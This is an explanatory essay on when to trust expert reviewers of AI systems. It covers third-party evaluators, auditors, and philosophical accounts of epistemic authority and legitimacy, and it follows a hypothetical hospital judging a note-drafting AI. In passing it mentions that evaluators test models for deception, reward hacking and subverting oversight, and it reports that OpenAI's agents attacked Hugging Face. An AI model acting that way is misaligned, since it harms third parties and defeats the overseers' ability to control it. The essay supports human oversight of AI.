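# When to defer to expert human reviewers of AI systems, and what makes their authority legitimate

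## What expert reviewers of AI systems do and what deferring to them means

People who build, buy or live with artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on someone else to judge whether a system works and whether it is safe. A company asks doctors to grade its chatbot's medical answers. A newspaper reader learns from an outside group whether an AI laboratory kept to its own safety rules. Both rely on a reviewer, meaning a human expert or group of experts who judges an AI system or the company that develops it.

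People relied on expert judgment long before AI. Investors act on an accountant's opinion of financial records they haven't examined, and philosophers have long asked when a layperson may reasonably take an expert's word. AI adds two complications. The field is young, so nobody has settled what qualifies someone to review AI systems, and the companies under review hold most of the information and choose many of the reviewers.

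### The people who do the reviewing

Some reviewers grade answers. For GDPval, a test of workplace tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, experienced professionals compared a model's work with that of a human in their own occupation, without knowing which was which. Other experts write the test questions or check that they are sound. For GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry published in 2023, specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same subject tried to answer them and criticised them. An error at that stage distorts the score of every system later tested on the questions.

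Specialist testers probe a system for a particular ability, often a dangerous one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If a model proves very capable in such a field, its developer may make it refuse certain requests from the general public.

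SecureBio is also a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's systems. The best known of these is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, partly because, as TIME reported in 2024, she felt that a neutral outside body should develop such tests. Her group first tested whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and copy itself across the internet, and later, more broadly, whether models can carry out complex tasks without oversight. Apollo Research looks for models that work against their developers' control. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assignment for six of its staff inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training gives a model an incentive to subvert oversight, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so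 in the company's internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which staff at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests of its models. The tests look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by a trick that defeats the purpose of the task), and Transluce will judge how much they catch.

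Governments have reviewers too. Britain set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and its technical staff have tested several companies' models before release. They do much the same work as the nonprofits, but they answer to ministers.

Auditors check a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and report a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify what the developers of the most capable systems claim about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Little current work goes that far. The paper proposes four levels of assurance and places the best of today's practice at the lowest. In October 2026, SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report by Anthropic, the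 developer of the Claude models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This came close to an audit because SecureBio was reviewing a company's written account of its own risks.

### A hospital's decision

Most people who have to decide whether to defer to a reviewer work outside the leading AI laboratories. In a hypothetical case, a vendor offers a hospital group an AI system that listens to consultations and drafts the notes doctors file after seeing patients. Three clinicians have read a batch of drafts and approved the system. The vendor sends the group's medical director a short summary with the clinicians' names, specialties and conclusion that the drafts are fit for clinical use, and asks the group to rely on it.

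The director does not know how many notes the three clinicians read, who picked the notes, or whether the clinicians could hear the recordings. She also does not know who paid them or how often they disagreed. She is a doctor and could probably grade a draft as well as they did.

### Why the verdict is hard to check

Brundage and colleagues name two obstacles for outsiders: many of the details that bear on safety are confidential, and interpreting them takes expertise. Either alone would be enough to keep most citizens from assessing those details themselves. Most could not interpret a training log if a company published it, and learning how would not give them access to unpublished logs.

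Some of the arguments for secrecy come from the companies that hold the information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, and conclude that independent experts must examine them on everyone else's behalf. Several members of the group work for organisations that do such reviews, so they also have a stake in the answer. Still, the alternative is to trust the company's own disclosures, which can be incomplete even when they are long. Anthropic publishes risk reports and model cards that run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights its chief executive's concession that "we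 are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even expert tests of a finished model miss risks that arise while a company uses the model internally, as well as risks that depend on how the company monitors its systems. Apollo would gain from deeper access, but the events of summer 2026 support its argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test.

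A developer is better placed to check reviewers' work because it has the model, the logs and engineers who can read them, and it can rerun a test. But it may lack the specialist's knowledge of biology or medicine, or an outsider's idea of where to look. An engineer can confirm that a biosecurity test ran as the testers described and still have to rely on their judgment that it covered what matters.

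The medical director has a more ordinary difficulty. To check the three clinicians, she would have to get the drafts and recordings and repeat the review, which is the work she wanted them to do for her.

### Deference, authority and legitimacy

Deferring to a reviewer means taking the verdict as a reason to believe or do something without being able to check it fully. The director defers to the three clinicians if she buys the system on the strength of their summary, but not if she repeats their work and reaches the same conclusion. She can also defer in part, for example by relying on them for notes in general practice and running her own trial in paediatrics.

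Deference makes sense only when the reviewer is more likely to be right about the question than the person who defers. This advantage is called epistemic authority ("epistemic" means related to knowledge), and it depends on the question and on the two people involved. A cardiologist may have it over a hospital administrator on whether a draft records a heart murmur correctly, but not over another cardiologist. The same cardiologist may have no epistemic authority over anyone on whether the software leaks data.

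In *Experts*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, since geniuses can go unrecognised and charlatans can be widely believed. He also holds that an expert must meet an absolute standard as well as outperform laypeople. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his time, though he did not know that the Earth orbits the sun. Franz Gall, who claimed to read personality from the shape of the skull, was never an expert at this, because nobody can competently judge personality that way.

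AI testers can answer some questions more reliably than others. A careful tester can know whether a model completed a given task in a given setting. How the model will behave outside that setting, or when it has noticed that it is being tested, is far less certain, and testers may be only slightly better than anyone else at predicting it. So differing assessments of testing can all be right. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME in 2024 that "the evals are not ready", referring to the evaluations companies and governments planned to rely on. Two years later Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people still had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. But Conrad Stosz of Transluce, himself an evaluator, counts test results among the industry's best evidence about safety.

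The person speaking may also not be the one with the expertise. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no complex mathematics but has a friend who is a world-famous mathematician and answers any question in a moment. Max can pass on answers that are almost always right, but he isn't an expert. A reviewer who passes on a company's figures without examining them is in the same position as Max, so anyone who relies on that reviewer is relying on the company.

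Philosophers disagree about how far deference should go. Grundmann defines treating someone as an epistemic authority as deferring to their judgements in the domain whatever other reasons one has. He notes that Jennifer Lackey instead sees experts as advisers whose judgements are weighty evidence. If a nurse had already shown the director a draft with the wrong dose in it, she would still defer to the reviewers if she treated them as authorities in Grundmann's sense, but on Lackey's view she would weigh the draft against their judgement.

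Epistemic authority does not give anyone the authority to decide what will be done. The nineteenth-century anarchist Mikhail Bakunin was glad to consult a bootmaker about boots but refused to let the bootmaker impose anything on him. The three clinicians may know better than anyone how often the drafts go wrong, but the hospital group must choose whether to buy the system.

People can easily confuse access with power when a reviewer works inside a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares embedded evaluators (outside reviewers who work alongside a developer's staff) with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their power, because bank supervisors act for a regulator that can compel a bank to change its conduct. Amodei's evaluators would verify that a company keeps to its safety practices, report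 incidents and help to assess its models and training, but nothing in his description would let them stop a release.

Authority of either sort is legitimate when its holder is entitled to it, whether or not people accept it. An industry may welcome a reviewer who has no good claim to be believed and shut out one who does. Reuters reported that experts worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their reviews. When either company admits a group, the public learns that the company accepts that group, but still needs its own reason to accept it.

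A reason to defer to a reviewer can rest on four grounds. Competence is the ability to judge the questions at issue reliably. Standing is recognition as a competent judge by the members and standards of a profession or practice. Independence is freedom from interests, ties or controls that could bias the verdict in favour of the party under review. Accountability means having to answer for the verdict to someone who can examine it and impose consequences. Even a reviewer who is strong on all four can say little about a system if the company gave them barely any access to it.

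### Developers and the public

A developer that defers to a reviewer has an interest in a favourable verdict, so it is likely to accept good news quickly and question bad news. Because it also controls the system, it has a fair chance of discovering the reviewer's mistakes. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If Goodfire misreads a model, those researchers may notice when a fix based on its reading fails.

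The public has no access to the system and usually cannot read the full report. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while everyone else will read a version from which OpenAI can ask to have confidential material removed. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division, with full reports for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A citizen who relies on the public version therefore defers to the evaluators and, for whatever is missing, to the few people who read the full report.

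The hospital group falls between these positions. It can run the note-drafting system and observe its output, but knows little about how the vendor built it. It is also not neutral, because it wants its doctors to spend less time typing.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

Until the attack on Hugging Face, few people outside the field had to think about expert review of AI systems. On 12 September 2026 Amodei, citing the attack and the growing use of AI to build its own successors, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, unveiled a safety accord. The companies pledged,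 among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stressed that the accord was voluntary.

In October Anthropic announced that it had begun to admit a group from METR and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. Several safety researchers told reporters they thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The same month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed putting auditing and embedded evaluators into law.

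METR is on both companies' lists, so much of what the public can learn about the inner workings of two of the leading developers will depend on one nonprofit's judgement.

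## Separating what a reviewer can settle from what others must decide

A group like METR can measure which tasks a model completes without help. The public usually wants to know whether the model is safe enough to release, which no measurement can settle alone. The answer depends on what the system does and how often, whether those results meet some standard, and which risks are acceptable and to whom. A reviewer's knowledge helps a lot with the first question, somewhat with the second, and only a little with the third.

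### What "fit for clinical use" contains

Suppose the hospital group's medical director gets more than the vendor's summary and learns that the three clinicians checked 300 drafts, and the notes that doctors had typed themselves, against recordings of the consultations. Six drafts contained a serious error, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy, as did nine of the doctors' notes. The clinicians are well placed to identify these errors because they can hear what the patient said and know what a note should contain.

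Whether the drafts are "fit for clinical use" depends on what the phrase means. The system passes if it means no more serious errors than doctors make, but fails if it means fewer than one serious error in a hundred notes, because the rate is two in a hundred. The clinicians can apply either standard, but they can't determine from their training which one the hospital should adopt.

Now suppose that 30 of the 300 consultations took place through an interpreter. Four of the six serious errors in the drafts came from those 30 consultations, compared with two of the nine in the doctors' notes. The system may make records safer for most patients and less safe for those who speak little English, while saving every doctor some typing. A cardiologist has no special knowledge of whether this trade-off is acceptable. The director could buy the system and switch it off for interpreted consultations,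 but this would be a decision about who should bear a risk.

People can also agree on a number and still disagree about the standard for judging it. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a paper on misinformation, treats the label "killer vaccine" for COVID-19 vaccines as misleading because it assumes a standard of safety far higher than people normally use. The European Medicines Agency's figures show about one reported death for every 100,000 doses, and the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths. An epidemiologist who only repeats the figure has not answered someone who holds vaccines to that higher standard.

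AI companies have also drawn different conclusions from similar test results. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. It seemed only slightly less capable of a cyberattack than Anthropic's Mythos, yet OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic had not released Mythos. The companies' safeguards may partly explain the difference, though the institute could not verify the final version of OpenAI's. Even with complete test results, each company would still have had to decide how much risk to impose on other people.

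### Estlund's objection

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls it the expert/boss fallacy to conclude that people have authority because they know more. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done, but he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even in medicine, Estlund holds, a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. A surgeon who is right about an operation still may not perform it on a competent adult who refuses.

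Estlund argues that authority over people needs a justification they could accept. He asks the reader to suppose that one religion is true. If knowing the truth conferred the right to rule, its believers could rule everyone else, including people who don't know that the believers are right. He discounts objections from the crazy and the vicious, but the justification must be acceptable to every other point of view, including many that are mistaken. He calls these points of view "qualified".

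In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund applies the test to a proposal to give economists extra votes. He argues that citizens could reasonably suspect that some trait that often accompanies higher education narrows people's moral vision. He does not claim that the suspicion is correct, but thinks it is enough that a reasonable person could hold it.

The same goes for people who review AI. Someone might suspect that researchers who have spent their careers on catastrophic risk give it too much weight, or that researchers who hope to work for the big laboratories give it too little. Either suspicion could be wrong and still be reasonable, so neither group's knowledge gives it the right to decide what risks everyone else must run. Their factual reports are different, because reviewers who report that a model completed a task are asking people to believe something without ordering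 them to do anything.

Estlund's objection also applies to developers. OpenAI knows more about GPT-5.5 than any outsider does, but Transformer argued that developers should not decide whether such a model is released. Developers also cannot always appeal to consent. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to bear the risk when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

Estlund's argument is about states, which can force people to obey. A hospital already has the power to buy software, so the argument doesn't rule out the purchase. But it is a reason not to let the three clinicians decide whether to buy just because they know the most about the errors.

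### When lay decisions do harm

The economist Bryan Caplan, whose proposal Estlund was criticising, replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too. If a panel of economists stops a majority from imposing a tariff, he argued, it mainly stops that majority from bossing consumers. He added that if it is arrogant to rule others because one knows better, it must be more arrogant to rule them without knowing better.

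In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed that majorities boss people. He said that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer, but that "because I know best" isn't one. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan called "because I know best" a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought the test of general acceptability came close to assuming that democracy is right.

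Caplan is right that ignorance can kill people. Hollebrandse (2025), in *Democracy, Legitimacy and Expertise*, imagines a head of government who is about to lift a pandemic lockdown at the unanimous request of parliament. Leading epidemiologists beg him not to, because many vulnerable people would die. A hospital board would make a smaller mistake of the same kind if it bought the note-drafting system because the demonstration was impressive, without asking about errors.

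Estlund still expects decisions to be informed, and his model is the jury. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make trials better than chance at identifying the guilty. A coin flip would be just as fair to both sides, but nobody would feel bound by the result. By the same reasoning, a lay body that refused to look at the test results would lose much of its claim to decide.

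Fabienne Peter gives experts a larger role. According to Hollebrandse's account of her 2023 book on political legitimacy, a decision can rest on the authority of people who know better what should be done, and it falls to the will of the citizens only when nobody does. But Peter notes in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise doesn't exist. Many questions about advanced AI are like that. *Authority and Expertise* adds that, in practice, citizens may have reason to follow different experts, so that no single expert has authority over all of them.

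A critic of Estlund proposes taking power from the ignorant instead of giving more to the experts. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that people with qualified views could reject rule by experts but not this arrangement. A hospital might adopt a mild version by barring board members from voting until they have read the error figures. Some people would go further and give reviewers a veto, because they think a reviewer who can only block a system rules nobody. But if the system made six serious errors where doctors made nine, a veto by the clinicians could expose patients to three more serious errors.

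### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values enter even into the factual questions that have so far seemed to belong to the expert. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

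A reviewer's verdict depends on how bad each kind of error would be, as well as on the evidence. Let p be the probability that a system is unsafe, M the harm done by approving an unsafe system, and F the loss from rejecting a safe one. Approval has the lower expected loss when pM is smaller than (1 − p)F, or when p is below F/(F + M). If approving an unsafe system is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, a reviewer should approve only when p is below 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. A reviewer who thinks there is a 5% chance that the system is unsafe should therefore approve it in the first case and reject it in the second, on the same evidence.

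The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the choice to whoever has to act. This is good advice for reviewers up to a point, and the director would learn more from the counts than from the words "fit for clinical use". But Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that to report a probability of 5%, a scientist must first accept the claim that the probability is 5%, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough.

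Heather Douglas found the same problem at an earlier stage of research. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) she examined studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting every ambiguous slide as a tumour makes the chemical look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while dismissing those slides may leave the public exposed.

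The clinicians face such choices with the drafts. If a patient says "chest pain on the stairs" and the draft records "chest discomfort", one clinician may call the error serious and another may not, so the reported total of six depends on how they resolved such cases. They must also decide what to say about the interpreted consultations, where the difference between four errors and two could easily be chance. They would need several hundred such consultations, instead of 30, to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Saying nothing in the meantime risks missing a harm to patients who already have trouble being understood, while issuing a warning may lead the hospital to withhold a useful tool for no good reason.

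In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may help settle how much evidence is enough but may not serve as evidence themselves. A clinician who hates typing, for example, should not count fewer errors for that reason. The director should still expect the clinicians' figures to reflect choices that other competent people might have made differently.

### Who sets the threshold

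A reviewer who picks the threshold for "safe enough" is making part of the client's decision, perhaps without noticing. If the clinicians privately took "fit" to mean "no worse than doctors", they chose on the hospital's behalf to accept two serious errors in every hundred notes. They should at least state the threshold and report the results in enough detail for a reader to apply a different one.

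Someone other than the reviewers can also set the threshold in advance, which is roughly how auditors already work. Before any testing, the hospital's board could list the errors that count as serious, set a maximum rate for all patients and another for interpreted consultations, and say how confident it needs to be that the true rates are below those limits. The clinicians would then count the errors and compare the results with the board's standard. They would find it harder to soften that standard after a disappointing result, and the vendor would have less to gain by pressing them to.

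This moves the value judgement to the board, but some of it stays in the review because clinicians still have to classify the ambiguous drafts. The board may also fail to foresee a fault, such as a draft that attributes the interpreter's own remark to the patient. A reviewer who finds such a fault should describe it and return the question to the board instead of forcing it into a category meant for something else.

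It also matters who writes the criteria. If the vendor writes them, the hospital adopts the vendor's view of acceptable risk, however scrupulous the reviewers are. A medical profession might claim that setting such standards is its job, but it would have to defend that claim separately. An AI company that sets the limits for its own models and hires outsiders to check whether it stayed within them would likewise have to justify its authority to set those limits.

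### Being accurate and being entitled

These distinctions are easy to overlook once a system is working well. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that theorists often confuse the legitimacy of automated decision systems with public acceptance, fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. These systems help make decisions about people in areas such as bail, hiring and health care.

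The public accepted Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think automated systems are especially likely to mislead the public, because they look objective, their workings are often secret, and people stop questioning things they use every day. Even if patients have grown used to a note-drafting system, that doesn't show that anyone was entitled to impose its risks on them.

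In discussing accuracy and expertise, Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish who may hold power from how the holder uses it and for what ends. You may be much better with money than a friend who spends impulsively, and have excellent plans for his savings, but that gives you no right to manage his account. Some philosophers disagree, including Joseph Raz, who ties legitimacy closely to how well an authority serves the people under it. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that good results can sometimes justify using illegitimate power, as when apartheid South Africa enforced its laws against murder, but they hold that this did not make the state more legitimate.

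They write about the people who build and run automated systems, but their account of how power shifts also applies to reviewers. They assume that a body whose powers are already legitimate, as a hospital's power to buy equipment may be, doesn't need new authorisation for each thing it does. A problem arises when automation lets outside experts make decisions that such a body used to make. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Courts that used it gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over who stayed in jail before trial. Reviewers who decide on their own what error rate is acceptable gain influence in a similar way, even if they are called advisers.

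Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent can justify such power when the stakes are high. Consent has to be informed and voluntary, but many people cannot understand how a system works, and a patient with only one hospital within reach can hardly go elsewhere. Reasons that everybody shares also tend not to settle the matter. In predicting reoffending, any threshold trades jailing people who would not have reoffended against releasing people who will, and reasonable citizens disagree about the right balance. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which people have equal influence over the decision, though they do not promise that it will produce fairer results.

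### The Sunstein test and the panel of peers

A 2025 exchange in *Nature* contrasted an expert judge with a lay one. The AI researcher Vinay Chaudhri argued, in an article excerpted in Briefly's *We need a new Turing test to assess AI's real-world knowledge*, that exam scores are poor guides to what AI systems can do at work. Some lawyers had been fined for filing briefs in which an AI system cited nonexistent cases. Models could pass the Chartered Financial Analyst exam and then do badly at simple tasks that firms give to junior analysts. Nobody would expect such mistakes from a person with the same marks, so the exams were failing to measure the skill they were meant to represent.

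Chaudhri instead suggested a "Sunstein test", in which a leading specialist interviews the system. His example was Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, who could lead the system into ambiguous and contradictory material and see whether it could handle it.

A reply in *Nature* (excerpted in Briefly's *Panels of peers are needed to gauge AI's trustworthiness*) agreed that such an interview is a good check of technical proficiency, but warned that it "risks anointing a select group of elites" as judges of whether an AI tool is trustworthy. The reply connected this to Cathy O'Neil's criticism that AI systems reflect the goals of the few people who build and control them. It called for panels of peers, arguing that experts are not enough.

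Each proposal suits a different part of judging whether a system is "safe enough". Sunstein could spot an invented precedent or a misread statute that a panel of non-lawyers would mostly miss. But if a legal-advice system gave excellent answers to companies and poor ones to tenants, Sunstein's scholarship would not give him the authority to decide whether a city should offer it to tenants. An interview is also a small sample, so even a brilliant one is weak evidence of how often a system invents a case in ten thousand ordinary queries. The focus on resembling a human master also has critics. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* arguing that evaluators should stop asking whether an AI system can imitate, match or replace a person.

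Lay panels have worked alongside experts elsewhere. In 2002 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. The council advised on the social values behind the institute's guidance and did not have to assess the clinical trials. In 2008 it considered when the institute should recommend treatments that cost more than its usual limit. The institute remained free to disagree with the council's advice.

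A panel needs good information, and whoever prepares its briefing can steer it. It could borrow a safeguard from Estlund's jury, whose members hear both sides and watch each side question the other's witnesses. Hollebrandse suggests that in democracies, lay people should scrutinise and control the experts while the experts test what the lay people say, and this also fits a panel. For example, if a panel member fears that the system will record conversations in the waiting room, an engineer can check whether it does.

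The medical director could convene a dozen patients, including several who need an interpreter, and have the clinicians explain the six errors, the nine errors and the uncertainty about the interpreted consultations. She could then ask the patients whether they would accept the system for interpreted consultations before anyone knows if it makes more mistakes there, and what they would want in return. She would have no reason to ask them whether a draft had recorded a dose correctly.

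## Judging whether a reviewer is competent

A panel of patients can say which risks it would accept, but judging whether a draft recorded a dose correctly takes clinical knowledge. The medical director still has to decide which clinicians to believe. Suppose three clinicians at another hospital read the same 300 drafts and counted 19 serious errors, where the vendor's team had counted six. The director could re-read the drafts and judge for herself, but an administrator with no medical training could not. Most people who read about tests of AI systems also lack the expertise to check the results themselves.

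### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinions on the subject, or none she trusts enough to use. Another expert could compare their answers with her own, but the novice has nothing to compare. The philosopher John Hardwig had earlier described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman thought novices could do better, and listed five kinds of evidence they might collect: the arguments each side offers, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who judge or certify experts, signs of interest or bias, and each expert's track record.

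Novices have trouble judging an expert's arguments because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can check them. He thinks a novice can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can look better informed than she is, and Grundmann gives debating skill almost no weight, since a quack may perform as well as a real expert. A report on an AI system usually comes without a rebuttal, so there may be no debate to watch. But the administrator can put one team's question to the other. If she asks how the vendor's clinicians decided which errors were serious and they can't tell her, she has some reason to doubt their competence, even if she knows no medicine.

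Agreement from other experts adds evidence only if they could have reached a different answer. Outsiders often cannot find a separate opinion on an AI developer. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a second verdict on those companies may come from the same people as the first.

Appraisals by other experts include degrees, licences and professional appointments. The administrator can look up whether a clinician is licensed to practise. A licence shows that other doctors found her competent at medicine, but not that she can find faults in machine-written notes. Appraisals can also go out of date. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

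Information about a reviewer's interests is often the easiest for an outsider to get, because it may only require asking who paid for the review. But it mainly gives reasons to discount a verdict, and a reviewer with no stake in the result can still be incompetent.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. A novice who cannot judge an expert's present answers can still judge some past ones, because some claims become checkable with time. Only astronomers can say now whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and check. A novice can conclude that someone who keeps getting such questions right must have some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can see whether the recommended repair fixed it. Once a few experts have proved themselves,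 people can also extend some trust to those whom the experts train or vouch for.

Some AI reviewers can build this kind of record. If a tester says that a model can break into a certain type of network, a demonstration can show that she is right. But there may never be an event that shows whether she is right that a model would be no help to an amateur trying to make a pathogen. Even when a claim can be checked, someone has to have kept a list of the reviewer's earlier verdicts and what followed. Goldman concedes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses' past performance, and a newspaper reader can do little more. For now, an outsider can most readily check an AI reviewer's interests and formal credentials, though neither measures skill at the task.

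### Levy's objection

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices cannot use the list as Goldman hoped, because each test requires the expertise they lack. Well-prepared industry advocates will out-argue genuine scientists who have no training in debate. Agreement counts only if the experts are independent enough, but scientists constantly depend on one another, and it takes an insider to distinguish healthy reliance from groupthink. To use appraisals by other experts, a novice must decide which appraisers to believe. In the dispute over climate change, each side accuses the other of distorting the record and following the money.

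Levy compares the novice with an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgment on a field outside her own. A specialist in the evolution of viruses, for example, usually lacks the competence to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. If trespassing experts are unreliable, a novice who judges between experts should be at least as unreliable. Levy accepts that people consult credentials and consensus, and that this is often reasonable, but he thinks that doing so only extends trust they already have. People who trust a climate-sceptic institute will trust its speakers, just as people who trust universities will trust a professor, and both groups may be checking credentials conscientiously. He would rather improve the signals that reach novices, much as governments and trade associations once made it safer to buy from strangers.

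The objection is strongest for long-running public disputes in which one side spends money to look expert, and most of Levy's examples are of this type. He allows that a track record can help when anyone can read it, but adds that disputes with such a record tend not to last, because people would already have used it to settle them. This assumes somebody has had time to compile the record. Independent testing of AI models is only a few years old, and a client may be the first person to ask how a tester's earlier verdicts turned out.

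A client can also create a record by testing the reviewers. The hospital's staff could take 50 notes they know to be sound, change the dose in 10, delete an allergy from another 10 and leave the other 30 unchanged. They could then count how many of the 20 altered notes each team of clinicians catches, and how many of the 30 sound ones it wrongly rejects. The administrator could mark the results herself because she would have the list of alterations. Levy is right that she cannot do without trust altogether, since she would still have to trust whoever chose the notes and the alterations, but this requires less trust than accepting either team's count.

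Planted errors also address a problem that Levy illustrates with a car mechanic. The driver can tell that the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a developer can confirm that a reported fault is real but can't easily tell what the tester missed. If the batch contains 20 known errors, the developer can count how many the tester missed. The method works less well for harms that nobody has seen, because somebody has to imagine a realistic version before planting it. Levy's objection is therefore stronger against the experts who assess catastrophic risks than against the three clinicians.

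Levy uses ChatGPT as an example of something whose success anyone can observe, since it either works or produces obvious nonsense. This is true when it breaks down, but a draft that says 50 milligrams where the doctor said 5 still reads well.

### When experience produces skill

When nobody has tested a reviewer directly, we can still ask whether her experience could have taught her the skill. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman started with opposing views on this question. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt that he understood each candidate. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set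 out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed.

They concluded that experience produces skilled intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had adequate opportunity to learn them, which in practice means repeated attempts with good, prompt feedback. In their handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler likewise report a consensus that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

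Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the cues they were using, including some that were missing from the medical literature. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein infer that the events were too complex for anyone to forecast.

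Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients.

A reviewer may feel as certain of an intuition she learned in a misleading environment as of one she learned in a reliable environment. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an opinion by the environment where the person formed it and her history of learning there, and giving little weight to how confident she sounds.

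The same person can be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. A 1992 review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, found expertise among astronomers, livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among psychiatrists, court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors may do well with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much less well with signs of fraud. Someone auditing an AI company could easily have a similar weakness, reliably establishing that the company ran every test its policy requires but failing to notice that someone had buried a bad result.

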